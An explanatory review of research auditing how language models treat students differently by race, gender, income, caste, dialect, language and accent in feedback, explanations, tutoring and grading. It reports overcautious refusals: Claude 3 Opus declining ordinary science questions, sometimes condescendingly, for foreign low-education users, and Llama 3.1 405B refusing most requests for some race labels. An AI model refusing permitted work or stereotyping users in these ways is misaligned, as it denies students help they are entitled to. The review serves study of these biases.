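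Most of these students appear to have received more praise and less criticism of their arguments. Researchers have found both habits in human teachers, especially white teachers commenting on minority students' work, and call them *positive feedback bias* and *feedback withholding bias*. GPT-4o wrote "Your personal story is powerful!" to a student labelled Black, and Llama-3.1 8B wrote "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" to one labelled female. A student labelled white got "Try to avoid vague statements like this" from Llama-3.3 70B. Low achievers were an exception and got terse corrections, while high achievers got suggestions that began with "consider".

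Some comments stereotyped students more crudely. GPT-3.5 suggested that a student write about how community service could empower "you and your peers as young Black leaders". GPT-4o advised a student labelled Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

The word lists are only indirect evidence of withheld criticism. Tan and colleagues did not count the criticisms each student received or ask teachers to rate the comments, so we can't tell from their results whether a typical student lost one useful comment in ten or one in two. The prompt also asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and, in some versions, stated the student's race, which could lead a model to treat race as a need.

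Tan and colleagues calculated what share of the feedback consisted of the 20 words they had picked for each student description, leaving out function words and topic words. The share of English-learner words rose from 4.9% at baseline to 8.7% when the prompt called the student an English learner. The words for Black students rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, and the words for female students only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Calling the student white also raised the share of "Black" words, to 1.4%, so mentioning any race seems to bring in some of this language. The method itself produces part of these increases, because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback in which they measured them.

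Tan and colleagues avoided that problem in a further test, which used newly generated feedback. They replaced each writer's description with a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily. Feedback for writers with Black-associated names used more of the "Black" words, and feedback for writers whose names were not white or not male used slightly more of the words for learning disability and low motivation. But these effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. A chatbot given only a name may therefore stereotype much less than the main results suggest.

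The words linked to race and gender also depended on the assignment. When Tan and colleagues analysed the two topics separately, 63–72% of the top words for descriptions of needs, achievement and motivation matched across topics, but only 24–38% did for race and gender. They counted only exact matches, and they note that many of the other words were near-synonyms. It is also easier to bring "systemic" problems and leadership into a letter about community service than into an essay about Martian rocks, so the form the stereotype takes may depend on the topic. An auditor of feedback on lab reports would need a new word list, and might find a weaker effect or none.

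### Two scores for unequal explanations

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested whether labelling a student changes the difficulty of the explanation a model gives. They told each of nine models that it was teaching, for example, a "low-income student" about exchange rates, and asked for an explanation suited to "the student's experience and prior knowledge". The 27 labels covered race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income.

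In one task, the model chose from ready-made explanations at three or five levels of difficulty. These texts make up the study's roughly 17,000 explanations and include news stories for English learners and solved maths problems. In the other task, the model wrote an explanation itself, and the researchers estimated its US school grade level by averaging three readability formulas.

They summarised the results with two scores. Let *F*(*s*) be the average level that a model gives to students with label *s*. Within a set of related labels, such as three levels of income, let *μ* be the mean of these averages and *σ* their standard deviation. Each label then gets a normalised score:

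*Z*(*s*) = (*F*(*s*) − *μ*) / *σ*

*Mean Absolute Bias* is the average of |*Z*(*s*)| over the labels in the set. *Maximum Difference Bias* is the highest *Z* minus the lowest. Suppose a model writes at grade 8 for low-income students, grade 10 for middle-income students and grade 11 for high-income students. The mean is 9.67 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so the normalised scores are −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07. Mean Absolute Bias is (1.34 + 0.27 + 1.07)/3, or 0.89, and Maximum Difference Bias is 1.07 + 1.34, or 2.41.

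Now suppose the three averages were 9.8, 10.0 and 10.1. The gaps and *σ* are each a tenth as large, so both scores are unchanged. With only two labels, the scores would always be 1 and 2, however close the averages were. As written, the formulas describe how a set of labels is spread out relative to its own variation, which is a poor guide to how much a student loses. This weakens the study's ranking of biases, in which income came highest on both scores, joined by disability on the second, and sex and race came lowest. Sounder evidence that the labels made some difference comes from a separate test of whether they fall in a consistent order across subjects, which gave *p* < 0.001 for nearly every set.

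The direction of the difference was less consistent. GPT-4o chose easier news stories for female students than for male students, and harder ones for disabled students than for able-bodied ones. But when it wrote its own explanations, it made them simpler for disabled students.

Some of the clearest problems were visible without any scoring. GPT-4o used apples and oranges to explain exchange rates to a low-income student, and assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. All the models often answered a "Hispanic" student in Spanish, although the request was in English. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation more than 90% of the time for students labeled "black" or "native american", and less than 20% of the time for every other label.

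### Caste, income and language of schooling

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) applied the same two tasks and scores to university-level science and maths in India and the United States. They gave the models whole profiles instead of single labels. Indian profiles combined caste, income, gender, disability, location, type of college, school board and language of schooling. American profiles used race instead of caste and omitted language of schooling. They sampled 100 profiles per country from about 5,000 possible combinations and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5-32B. Some of the problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), India's most prestigious engineering colleges.

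Income had the most consistent effect. All four models gave high-income students more complex explanations, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) from 0.21 to 0.81. The 0.81 comes from a version of the choosing task in which Qwen played the student and picked an explanation for itself. On the same maths problems, the largest income effect in written explanations was 0.42. The 0.21 comes from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote at grade 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones, a difference few readers would notice.

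Three of the four models also wrote more simply for students schooled in Hindi or a regional language than for those schooled in English. Every prompt was in English, so the models were responding only to the stated language of schooling. Gupta and colleagues call this the largest effect in their study because, on one set of maths problems, the most complex tenth of explanations were all written for English-medium profiles. But the effect size was modest (0.14 to 0.26), while the effect size for disability reached 0.43.

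Caste had no significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons, and race had almost none outside Qwen. For GPT-4o-mini on the entrance-exam problems, the difference was 0.00 between the General category and the Scheduled Castes, the official term for the groups once called untouchable. Gupta and colleagues suggest that caste may work indirectly, through attributes such as the type of college. That is plausible in Indian society, but the researchers set both attributes in the experiment, so caste could not affect college there. A simpler explanation is that caste added little once a profile stated income and college.

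The widest gap, 2.55 grade levels, was between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles, which differ in every trait. A more common comparison, between a high-income student at an IIT and a low-income student at a state college, gave a gap of 1.15 grade levels.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that disadvantages compound rather than add up. They cite the variance of the grade levels, which rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as they added attributes to the profiles, but it would also rise if each attribute had only its own separate effect. Their better evidence is that disability lowered the level by different amounts in different castes: 1.06 grades for students from the Scheduled Tribes (officially recognised indigenous groups), 0.74 for General students and 0.54 for Scheduled Caste students. This is an interaction, though the size of the drop doesn't follow the order of caste disadvantage.

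### Is a simpler explanation a worse one?

These results matter to students only if the grade level of an explanation says something about its value. Readability formulas work from surface features of a text. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, one of the three in both studies, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

A text with 18 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores at grade level 9.1. Shortening the sentences to 11.5 words lowers the score to 6.6 without changing the vocabulary or the reasoning. This drop is almost as large as the 2.55-grade gap, and many editors would consider the shorter sentences an improvement.

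An example from Gupta and colleagues shows how little the score captures. Qwen explained a problem about a lamp and a capacitor connected in series to a 200-volt alternating supply, with 100 volts across the lamp. Its explanation scored grade 18.7 for a high-income man at an IIT and grade 8.4 for a low-income, disabled student from a rural area.

Both contain the same physics mistake, though the one at grade 18.7 states it in longer sentences. They subtract 100 from 200 to get the voltage across the capacitor, but the two voltages peak at different moments and combine like the sides of a right triangle, so the answer is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts.

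The simpler explanation had a drawback. Gupta and colleagues had capped the length, and it reached the cap while still covering the basics, whereas the other student's explanation went on to the final steps. A student who had never studied capacitors might still have preferred the simpler one. Gupta and colleagues say that they do not treat simplicity "as inherently inferior" and do not claim that any level is best. They object to setting the level by who students are instead of what they know. The gap is a fault by this standard of shown ability, even if some students benefit from it.

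The prompts in both studies asked for an explanation suited to the student but gave the models almost no information beyond the student's identity. They included no marks, earlier answers or questions. Few students would begin a chat by stating their caste or income, although a school's records could supply this information. Weissburg and colleagues describe their test as a simulation of a first meeting, before a tutor has learned anything about the student's work.

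### Cues inside the student's work

Identity can also show in the work a student hands in. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) replaced male words with female ones in 300 student essays, so that "he" became "she" and "cowboys" became "cowgirls", and made the opposite change in 300 others. Six models then wrote feedback on the original and altered versions.

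The researchers converted each piece of feedback into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. They measured the distance between the feedback on the two versions and compared it with the distances after shuffling the texts at random. On this measure, changing male words to female ones significantly changed the feedback from all six models, with effect sizes of about 0.26 to 0.29, while changing female words to male ones had no significant effect in any of them.

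This result may have explanations other than a reaction to women. The two sets contained different essays. Some of the essays with male words were about "Seagoing Cowboys", a reading passage with a male main character called Luke. An essay that calls Luke "she" no longer matches the passage, and a careful teacher might comment on that. The swapped words also describe the people in an essay, who may not share the writer's gender. Finally, the distance between two texts doesn't show which is better.

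In a second experiment, Du and colleagues kept the essays the same and described the writer as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed one. DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no detectable difference. The other three models showed differences, with effect sizes between John and Emily of about 0.2 for GPT-5 mini, 0.6 for GPT-4o mini, and 1.2 for the small Llama-3-8B.

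Du and colleagues then read samples of the feedback from GPT-4o mini and Llama and, like Tan and colleagues, found it warmer and more personal for female students. They also found it more controlling, with orders such as "Avoid overly complex sentences" where John would get a suggestion. But in their counts for GPT-4o mini, the rate of language that supports a student's autonomy was lowest for Alex, the gender-neutral student, at 25.5, compared with 27.1 for Emily and 28 for John. Tan and colleagues found "consider" and "may" more often in feedback to female students, which suggests less controlling feedback. The finding of greater warmth therefore looks repeatable, but the finding of greater control does not.

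In an early test by Warr, ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the race, family income and type of school in the student's profile, according to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a 2025 review. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a study presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, looked for a similar effect in maths. The researcher wrote two versions of a piece of homework with the same sums and the same errors. In one, the pupil's mother buys quinoa at Whole Foods, an expensive grocery chain, and in the other she buys rice at Dollar General, a discount store. Eight models marked each version 30 times. Four of the six answers were right, so the mark should always have been 67%.

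Five of the models gave both versions full marks every time, missing every mistake, so their identical scores don't show whether they would treat mistakes equally. Of the other three, GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference, GPT-4 Turbo gave the richer-sounding version about 2 percentage points more, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it about 10 more.

A ten-point difference could change a pupil's grade, but the study used only one pair of texts, so it can't show that signs of wealth in general have this effect. The poorer-sounding version also mentions quinceañeras, which many Latin American families hold for a girl's fifteenth birthday, so it signals ethnicity as well as income.

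### Newer models and fuller information

Most of these models are now old. Sparks (2026) notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that *Marked Pedagogies* did not include the newest models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The studies of more recent models used different tasks, so they are not strict replications.

Zhao and colleagues tested five AI tutors, including GPT-5 mini, on a benchmark that measures the quality of tutoring instead of its reading level. Each tutor worked through the same maths, physics and chemistry questions with a simulated student, and only the tutor's information about that student changed. The gaps were widest in physics, for students' first language and immigration background. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every difference favours the same group, the gap for first language averaged 0.28 for a 70-billion-parameter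 DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini.

These averages leave out the direction of each difference, so they don't show which students got the worse tutoring. Chance also keeps them above zero in practice. With the 150 physics questions that GPT-5 mini received, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 0.08, so the model's 0.21 probably reflects a real difference, but gaps near the benchmark's threshold of 0.10 may be noise. Names affected GPT-5 mini less than stated identities did, as in the essay study. But stated identities barely affected the small Llama model, while its physics average reached 0.21 when it was given only a name, so an auditor can't assume that names always have the weaker effect.

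*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on recent models because the study also varied how much information the models received about the student. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, played a school counsellor and answered multiple-choice questions about 900 short case descriptions. Each description referred once to "a student" and 14 times to a student with a label such as "low-income" or "Asian female", for 243,000 answers in all. After a false discovery rate correction, 14.7% of 756 comparisons with the unlabelled student were statistically significant.

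When the description contained little except the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the unlabelled student on a four-point scale for graduation planning, and affluent students scored 0.39 above. Averaged over all groups, the absolute difference fell from 0.19 points with vague descriptions to 0.07 with concrete ones that gave marks and attendance. The label-only prompts in the explanation studies therefore probably show the bias near its worst. DeepSeek Reasoner was an exception, and still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher on average when the description included ordinary marks.

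The counselling study also found leniency similar to the generous feedback on essays. When the description was vague and negative, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student. The difference was 0.56 points for African American males considered for a gifted programme. This leniency might help a student who has been described unfairly, but it might also keep a struggling student from getting support.

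GPT-5.2 came closest to a null result, with a significant difference for only one of the 14 groups, working-class students. Adamczyk and colleagues averaged each group's differences across six kinds of decision before testing them, so favourable and unfavourable treatment could partly cancel out. The models also answered with a single letter, so the experiment could not show whether GPT-5.2 would write differently to two students for whom it chose the same option.

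Some teachers already leave students' identities out of what they tell AI tools. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids giving it background on particular students. Instead, she might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should now aim for four or five.

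## Experiments on language, dialect and accent

The language a student uses reveals some of her background even when she doesn't mention it. Auditors test for three kinds of bias related to language. The first is worse answers in some languages, such as a poorer explanation of photosynthesis in Hausa than in English. The second is worse answers to questions written in an English dialect or with a learner's mistakes. The third is harsher judgement of people because of how they write or speak. A chatbot could correctly solve every maths problem written in African American English and still use unflattering words when a teacher asks it to describe the pupil who wrote them.

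Bias linked to language is harder to test for than bias linked to names. A paired-prompt test should change only one detail, but translating a prompt changes every word, so auditors put much of their effort into keeping the meaning the same.

### The same exam in other languages

The usual method is to translate an English exam and compare scores. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) gave 36 models the same 11,829 multiple-choice questions in each of 29 languages. The models did well in high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and markedly worse in low-resource ones, by up to about 24 percentage points. Most users would see a smaller gap, and the models are now at least a year old.

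*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) tested models on four tasks that are closer to teaching than exam questions are: spotting a student's misconception, giving feedback on it, tutoring in conversation and grading translations. The models did reasonably well in most of the languages, but often worse than in English, and they generally did better in languages with more training text. The study recommends that schools check a model in their own language and on their own task before using it.

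That check is needed even when a company lists a language as supported. In *AfriVox*, Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026) tested how models that take speech as input handle 20 African languages and more than 100 African accents of English. They found large disparities even for languages that the models supposedly support.

Translation errors alone can create a score gap between languages. Suppose a model would get 85% of a four-option exam right in any language, but the translator has garbled one question in twenty so badly that the model can only guess. Its score falls to 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 25, or 82%, and the audit shows a three-point gap caused entirely by the translation. Machine translation tends to make more errors in low-resource languages, where auditors also expect models to be weak, so the two causes are easy to confuse. Auditors can check for this by having bilingual teachers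 correct a sample of the questions and seeing how much of the gap remains.

Even a perfectly translated test can measure the wrong knowledge. *Global MMLU* (2024), which extended a widely used American exam set to 42 languages, found that 28% of the questions need culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that need geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. A model that knows American history in Hausa would do well on such a test but might not help a pupil in Kano prepare for a Nigerian exam. *INCLUDE* (2024) avoids this problem by collecting questions from local exams in 44 languages. But its questions differ between languages, so a lower score in one language may only mean that the exam was harder.

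Local conventions can affect a model's accuracy even within one language. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) asked factual questions in English and found that accuracy fell when a question used a measurement system other than the model's default. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but took more computation, so users of less familiar systems would wait longer or pay more for the same answer.

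### Questions in dialect

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested eight recent models on about 1,200 problems in coding, logic, maths and planning, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. African American English is a dialect with its own grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is" in some sentences. The table shows the percentage of problems that six of the models solved when they reasoned step by step.

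| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-3, larger version | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3, larger version | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3, smaller version | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3, larger version | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 |

All eight models did worse overall in African American English than in standard English, although a few did slightly better on single tasks. With reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 8.9% in standard English to 12.0% in African American English. That is about one extra wrong answer in every 32 problems, and it raises the error rate by about a third because the model makes so few mistakes in standard English. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also did worse in African American English, solving 59.6% of the problems compared with 63.3% in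 standard English.

Yang also examined one possible cause of the accuracy gap, the step that splits text into tokens. A common word such as "building" may be one token, while "buildin'" may take three, and African American English needed slightly more tokens per word with every tokeniser in the study. Yang then made nine smaller models read the problems one character at a time, which removes this difference. The accuracy gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four, so the way text is split when a model reads the question can't be the main cause.

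Training seems to matter more. Each training text slightly adjusts a model's internal numbers, and the same problem written in two dialects should produce similar adjustments. Yang found that these adjustments were less alike than those from two unrelated texts in standard English. This suggests that what a model learns in one dialect carries over poorly to the other, though the similarity of the adjustments did not reliably predict which problems a model got right.

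Later training on human preferences may add to the problem. Developers often use a *reward model*, which scores possible answers and so steers the chatbot towards the kind people chose. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models favoured replies in mainstream white English even when the prompt was in African American English. Yang instead had ten reward models score the same answer after a standard English version and a dialect version of the question. Five gave a higher score after the standard version, three after the dialect version, and two showed no clear difference. The evidence that reward models favour standard English in replies is stronger than the evidence that they give lower scores when the question is in dialect.

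*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a text in African American English and measured the probability each assigned to two continuations, one in the same dialect and one in standard English. All six assigned a higher probability to the standard English version. The results were more mixed when the models had to pick a continuation. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to even. If a pupil writes a story with dialogue in her own dialect and asks a model for the next few lines, a switch to standard English would overwrite her choice, though a teacher might welcome the same switch in a formal essay.

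### Questions in a learner's English

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese, such as requests to summarise or edit a text, and had a model translate each one into English several times at different levels of skill. The levels ran from 1 to 4 on five qualities from a rubric for second-language writing: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like). Then 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered 5,000 of these prompts. Another model, with access to a good translation of the original request, scored the replies from 1 to 5.

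Replies to misspelled requests tended to be worse, though they were not misspelled themselves. A one-point rise in one of the request's qualities was associated with a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. If the effect is linear, raising one quality from the lowest level to the highest would improve the reply by 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

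Content and mechanics mattered most. Content scores only partly reflect a student's English, because undeveloped ideas also score low on the rubric. Even a human tutor would struggle to answer a request that leaves out half of what the student wants. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared prompts with closely matched meanings. Better spelling and punctuation still went with better replies, while better grammar went with slightly worse ones. The study gives learners some reason to check their spelling before asking, but little reason to worry about grammar.

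The study also has weaknesses as evidence about real learners. A model wrote the imperfect English, all of it started from Chinese, and the judge's scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.55). The study covers only the first reply. A student can ask again, but Zhou and colleagues point out that having to do so is a burden.

### Users with less education or less fluent English

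The best-known study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), kept the questions in standard English and changed the description of the person asking. It used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The researchers put a short biography before each question and gave both to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another described Alexei, who "come from small village in Russia" and likes fishing and old cars.

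In the main experiment, all three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for users with little education and for non-native speakers. Accuracy dropped most for non-native speakers with little education. The differences on SciQ were smaller, and they were not significant for GPT-4.

Alexei and the neuroscientist differ in much more than schooling. A further test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues is more informative because it used pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies, and changed only the education level and the country. The table gives the percentage of science questions answered correctly.

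| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, high education | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, high education | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, low education | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, low education | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

The three models behaved quite differently here. GPT-4's score hardly changed, although it fell two to three points with another set of low-education biographies. Claude lost four points for the American with little education and 26 for the Iranian. Llama did much worse with any biography, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. This looks more like the effect of irrelevant text on a small model than a bias against vulnerable users. On TruthfulQA, Llama even did better for the less educated Iranian than with no biography.

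Refusals partly explain Claude's large drop, because the study measured accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly. Across both question sets, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Its refusal rate was no higher than that baseline for Americans with little education and barely higher for highly educated foreigners, so the combination of being foreign and having little education seems to have triggered the extra refusals. GPT-4 refused almost no questions from any group, and Llama refused 1.8% of questions from foreign users with little education, slightly less than with no biography.

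Claude refused to answer some users' questions about nuclear power, anatomy or the attacks of 11 September 2001, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users. In other refusals it was patronising, telling one user that the terms were "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, against less than 1% of those to highly educated users. The 43.7% is a share of refusals, not of all answers.

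The researchers concede that the biographies are caricatures, and few students introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. The test is closer to using a chatbot that has stored a user's schooling and home country from earlier conversations. Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, describes a more realistic experiment, in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave ChatGPT messages in several varieties of English in 2024. Its replies to the non-standard varieties contained more stereotyping and condescension.

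The models in the MIT study date from early 2024, and several generations have replaced them since. *Study*, an article from MIT News, reports that Poole-Dayan presented the work at the AAAI conference in January 2026. The presentation drew new attention to the results, but the experiments were by then about a year and a half old. Although they are good evidence that a leading chatbot once behaved this way, they don't reliably show how the chatbots pupils use today behave.

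*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) is the closest thing to a re-test, though it covers only part of the question. It compared users who state an identity with users whose dialect only suggests it. The study asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In one condition, the user wrote in standard English and said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In the other, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

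The models refused more often when told that the user was Black, and less often when the instruction was written in dialect. Replies to dialect prompts were also slightly closer to the Wikipedia text, but more negative in tone on sensitive subjects. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training has taught the models to react to explicit words for identity. If so, results from the MIT biographies may overstate the effects on people who never describe themselves.

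But Haq and Saldías did not vary education or English proficiency, and did not score answers to exam questions. They also used a single sentence for each dialect, so another wording might give a different result. The African American English sentence begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which many speakers would take for a parody.

### Judging the person who wrote it

Researchers use the *matched-guise* method to test whether a system judges speakers of a dialect more harshly. In the original version, from 1960, people listened to the same passage in two accents or languages and then described the speakers. *Aligning to What?* (2025) recounts that Hofmann and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2024, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

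In one experiment, researchers paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard English and asked a model what the writer of each text was like. For each pair *i*, let *aᵢ* be the probability the model gives an adjective after the African American English version and *sᵢ* the probability after the standard one. The adjective's score is the average of log(*aᵢ*/*sᵢ*) over all pairs. If the probability of "lazy" were 0.02 after the first version and 0.01 after the second, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means that the model links the adjective more strongly to African American English than to standard English.

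The text never mentioned race, but the models still linked the dialect to negative traits and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. When Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans explicitly, the descriptions were more positive. This contrast was sharpest in newer models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. An auditor who tested only stated race would have seen flattering answers and missed the prejudice against the dialect. However, in *Aligning to What?*, all the models also gave negative descriptions when race was stated.

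Later studies used different measures and dialects. Kondapally replaced word probabilities with ratings on a scale and took the majority of five runs, which is closer to how a teacher would use a chatbot. As described earlier, Kondapally found stronger bias in side-by-side comparisons.

Comparing African American English with standard American English also can't separate the effects of race and prestige, because African American English is both associated with a racial group and low in prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Speakers of both are mostly Black, but the standard variety has more prestige. Models that react only to race should treat the two about equally, while models that react to prestige should treat Pidgin worse.

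Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten open-weight models judged writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four language varieties. The models produced more than half a million scores for words such as "reliable" and "shady", and the researchers found that they tied different varieties to different stereotypes. Orji says any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". That is a little too strong, because rewriting a sentence can also make it more formal or less friendly without changing its literal meaning.

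Findings about tenants and adjectives do not show whether dialect lowers marks on real essays or makes an AI-writing detector flag them. Answering that requires tests on such essays. But some researchers already rely on models to choose adjectives, for instance when a sociologist has a model label thousands of posts as angry or calm. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each in both dialects, and repeated each task 50 times.

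The main test in that study compared average labels for each pair of texts, so it did not treat the 144,402 responses as independent evidence. The labels followed racial stereotypes, as the study's title indicates. This is worse for the sociologist than random error, which tends to average out over thousands of posts. If a model is more likely to label posts in one dialect as angry, more posts will only make her more confident of a false difference between groups.

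### Accents

When a pupil speaks to an AI tutor instead of typing, she may get a low score because the system failed to recognise her words. AI may recognise some accents less accurately than others. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* examines this possibility by comparing AI with human experts. Better speech recognition would address these errors, but it would not help if the system recognised every word and still marked the speaker down.

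An auditor can separate transcription errors from biased scoring by recording one script in several accents and asking a model both to transcribe each recording and to rate its content. At least some of the speakers should be real people, because a synthetic accent may have oddities that no real speaker has. If the transcripts are all accurate but some accents still get lower scores for content, transcription errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

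The content is the same each time because the script is. If the model had misheard "mitosis" as "my toes is", that would explain a low score for a biology answer, but the transcript would contain the same mistake. Accurate transcripts would therefore be evidence against mishearing, but they wouldn't rule it out, because a model may recognize words more accurately when transcribing them than when rating them. Giving the model only the written script would be a useful further check. If the scores then become equal, the sound of the voice made the difference.

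*Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) also rules out mishearing, by pairing the same native-speaker recording with pictures of different people. In English, most of the closed commercial models reported a foreign accent when the face was Asian. In Korean, the same models rated speakers as more competent when the recording came with a face, and the gain was largest for white and Black faces. A system that grades oral exams on camera could therefore misjudge a pupil even if it handles her voice perfectly.

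How much an accent matters also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people to measure how far the distribution of a model's answers shifts between accents. In a second set of recordings, from 24 speakers, the average shift was 8.25 when users wanted advice and 1.97 when the task was to review a candidate. The pattern was the same in the first set, and the models ranked similarly (a correlation of 0.76). A shift doesn't necessarily mean the answers are worse. The result matches the written tests, where salary advice varied more with identity than answers to exam questions did.

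Audio models can also show bias when they answer exam questions read aloud. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) gave them multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean, mostly in synthetic voices with different accents. Cloned voices of real speakers produced closely matching patterns of bias. The researchers then played the English recordings at three speeds and three volumes. Changing the speed by a quarter either way affected the answers noticeably more than changing the volume by half. Learners often speak slowly, so if pace varies along with accent in an audit, auditors may mistake an effect of speed for an effect of accent.

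## Comparisons with essays already scored by people

An auditor can also use a large collection of real, unaltered student essays that people have already scored, with no invented names or biographies. A model scores each essay without being told anything about the writer, and the auditor subtracts the human score from the model's score to get the model's error. If the collection records the writers' backgrounds, the auditor can check whether the average error differs between groups. But nobody assigned the students to groups at random, so the groups' essays may also differ in quality, length and topic.

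Few collections of essays scored by people can be used to test AI scoring for demographic bias. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) found only two public ones with demographic information. The larger, PERSUADE 2.0, holds more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Trained raters scored them from 1 to 6, and the records include each writer's gender, race or ethnicity, economic status, disability status and English-learner status. A later collection, ASAP 2.0, builds on PERSUADE 2.0.

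### Why the human score matters

Suppose a model gives essays that human raters scored 3 an average score of 2.5, and essays they scored 5 an average of 3.5, regardless of who wrote them. Two groups have each written 100 essays.

| | Essays scored 3 by humans | Essays scored 5 by humans | Human average | Model average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Group B | 80 | 20 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

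The model scores both groups lower than the raters do, and group A loses 0.3 points more than group B. Group A loses more only because it wrote more of the strong essays, which this model marks down most. Among essays with the same human score, the model takes off the same amount whichever group wrote them. *Conditioning* on the human score, which means comparing only essays that the raters scored the same, would therefore show no difference between the groups here. In other data, it can reveal a difference that the overall averages hide.

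The best-known result of this kind comes from Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS (Educational Testing Service), a large American testing organisation. The Hechinger Report describes a June 2024 draft in which they had GPT-4o score 13,121 PERSUADE essays with the same scoring guide as the human raters. The raters' average score was 3.7 and GPT-4o's was 2.8. GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the raters did, on average, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (3.2 instead of 4.3). Asian American students still had the highest average of any group.

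These averages do not show whether GPT-4o would give a lower mark to an Asian American student than to a white student for equally good essays. The raters gave 732 essays a 6 and GPT-4o gave only three, so it was bound to lower the average more for whichever group wrote the best essays. Newer models also compress the scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open-weight models scored 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays. They gave an average of 2.15 to essays that raters had scored 1 and 4.00 to essays that raters had scored 6, so each additional point from the raters corresponded to only about 0.37 more from the models.

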